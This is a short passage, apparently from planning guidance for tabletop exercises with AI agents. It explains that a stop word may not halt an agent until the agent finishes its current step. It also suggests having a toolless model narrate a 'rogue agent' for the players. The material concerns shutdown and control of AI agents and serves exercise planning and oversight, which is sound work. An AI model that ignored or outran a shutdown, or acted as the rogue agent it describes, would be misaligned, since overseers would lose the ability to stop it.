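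Control should try the shutdown on a harmless agent before the exercise begins. A stop word may not halt an agent immediately because, unlike a person who listens while acting, the agent may not read a new message until it has finished a step. For a tabletop exercise, the planner can avoid this problem by using a model without tools to describe what the rogue agent does next and having a person read the description to the players. Only an exercise that tests the shutdown itself needs a live agent.
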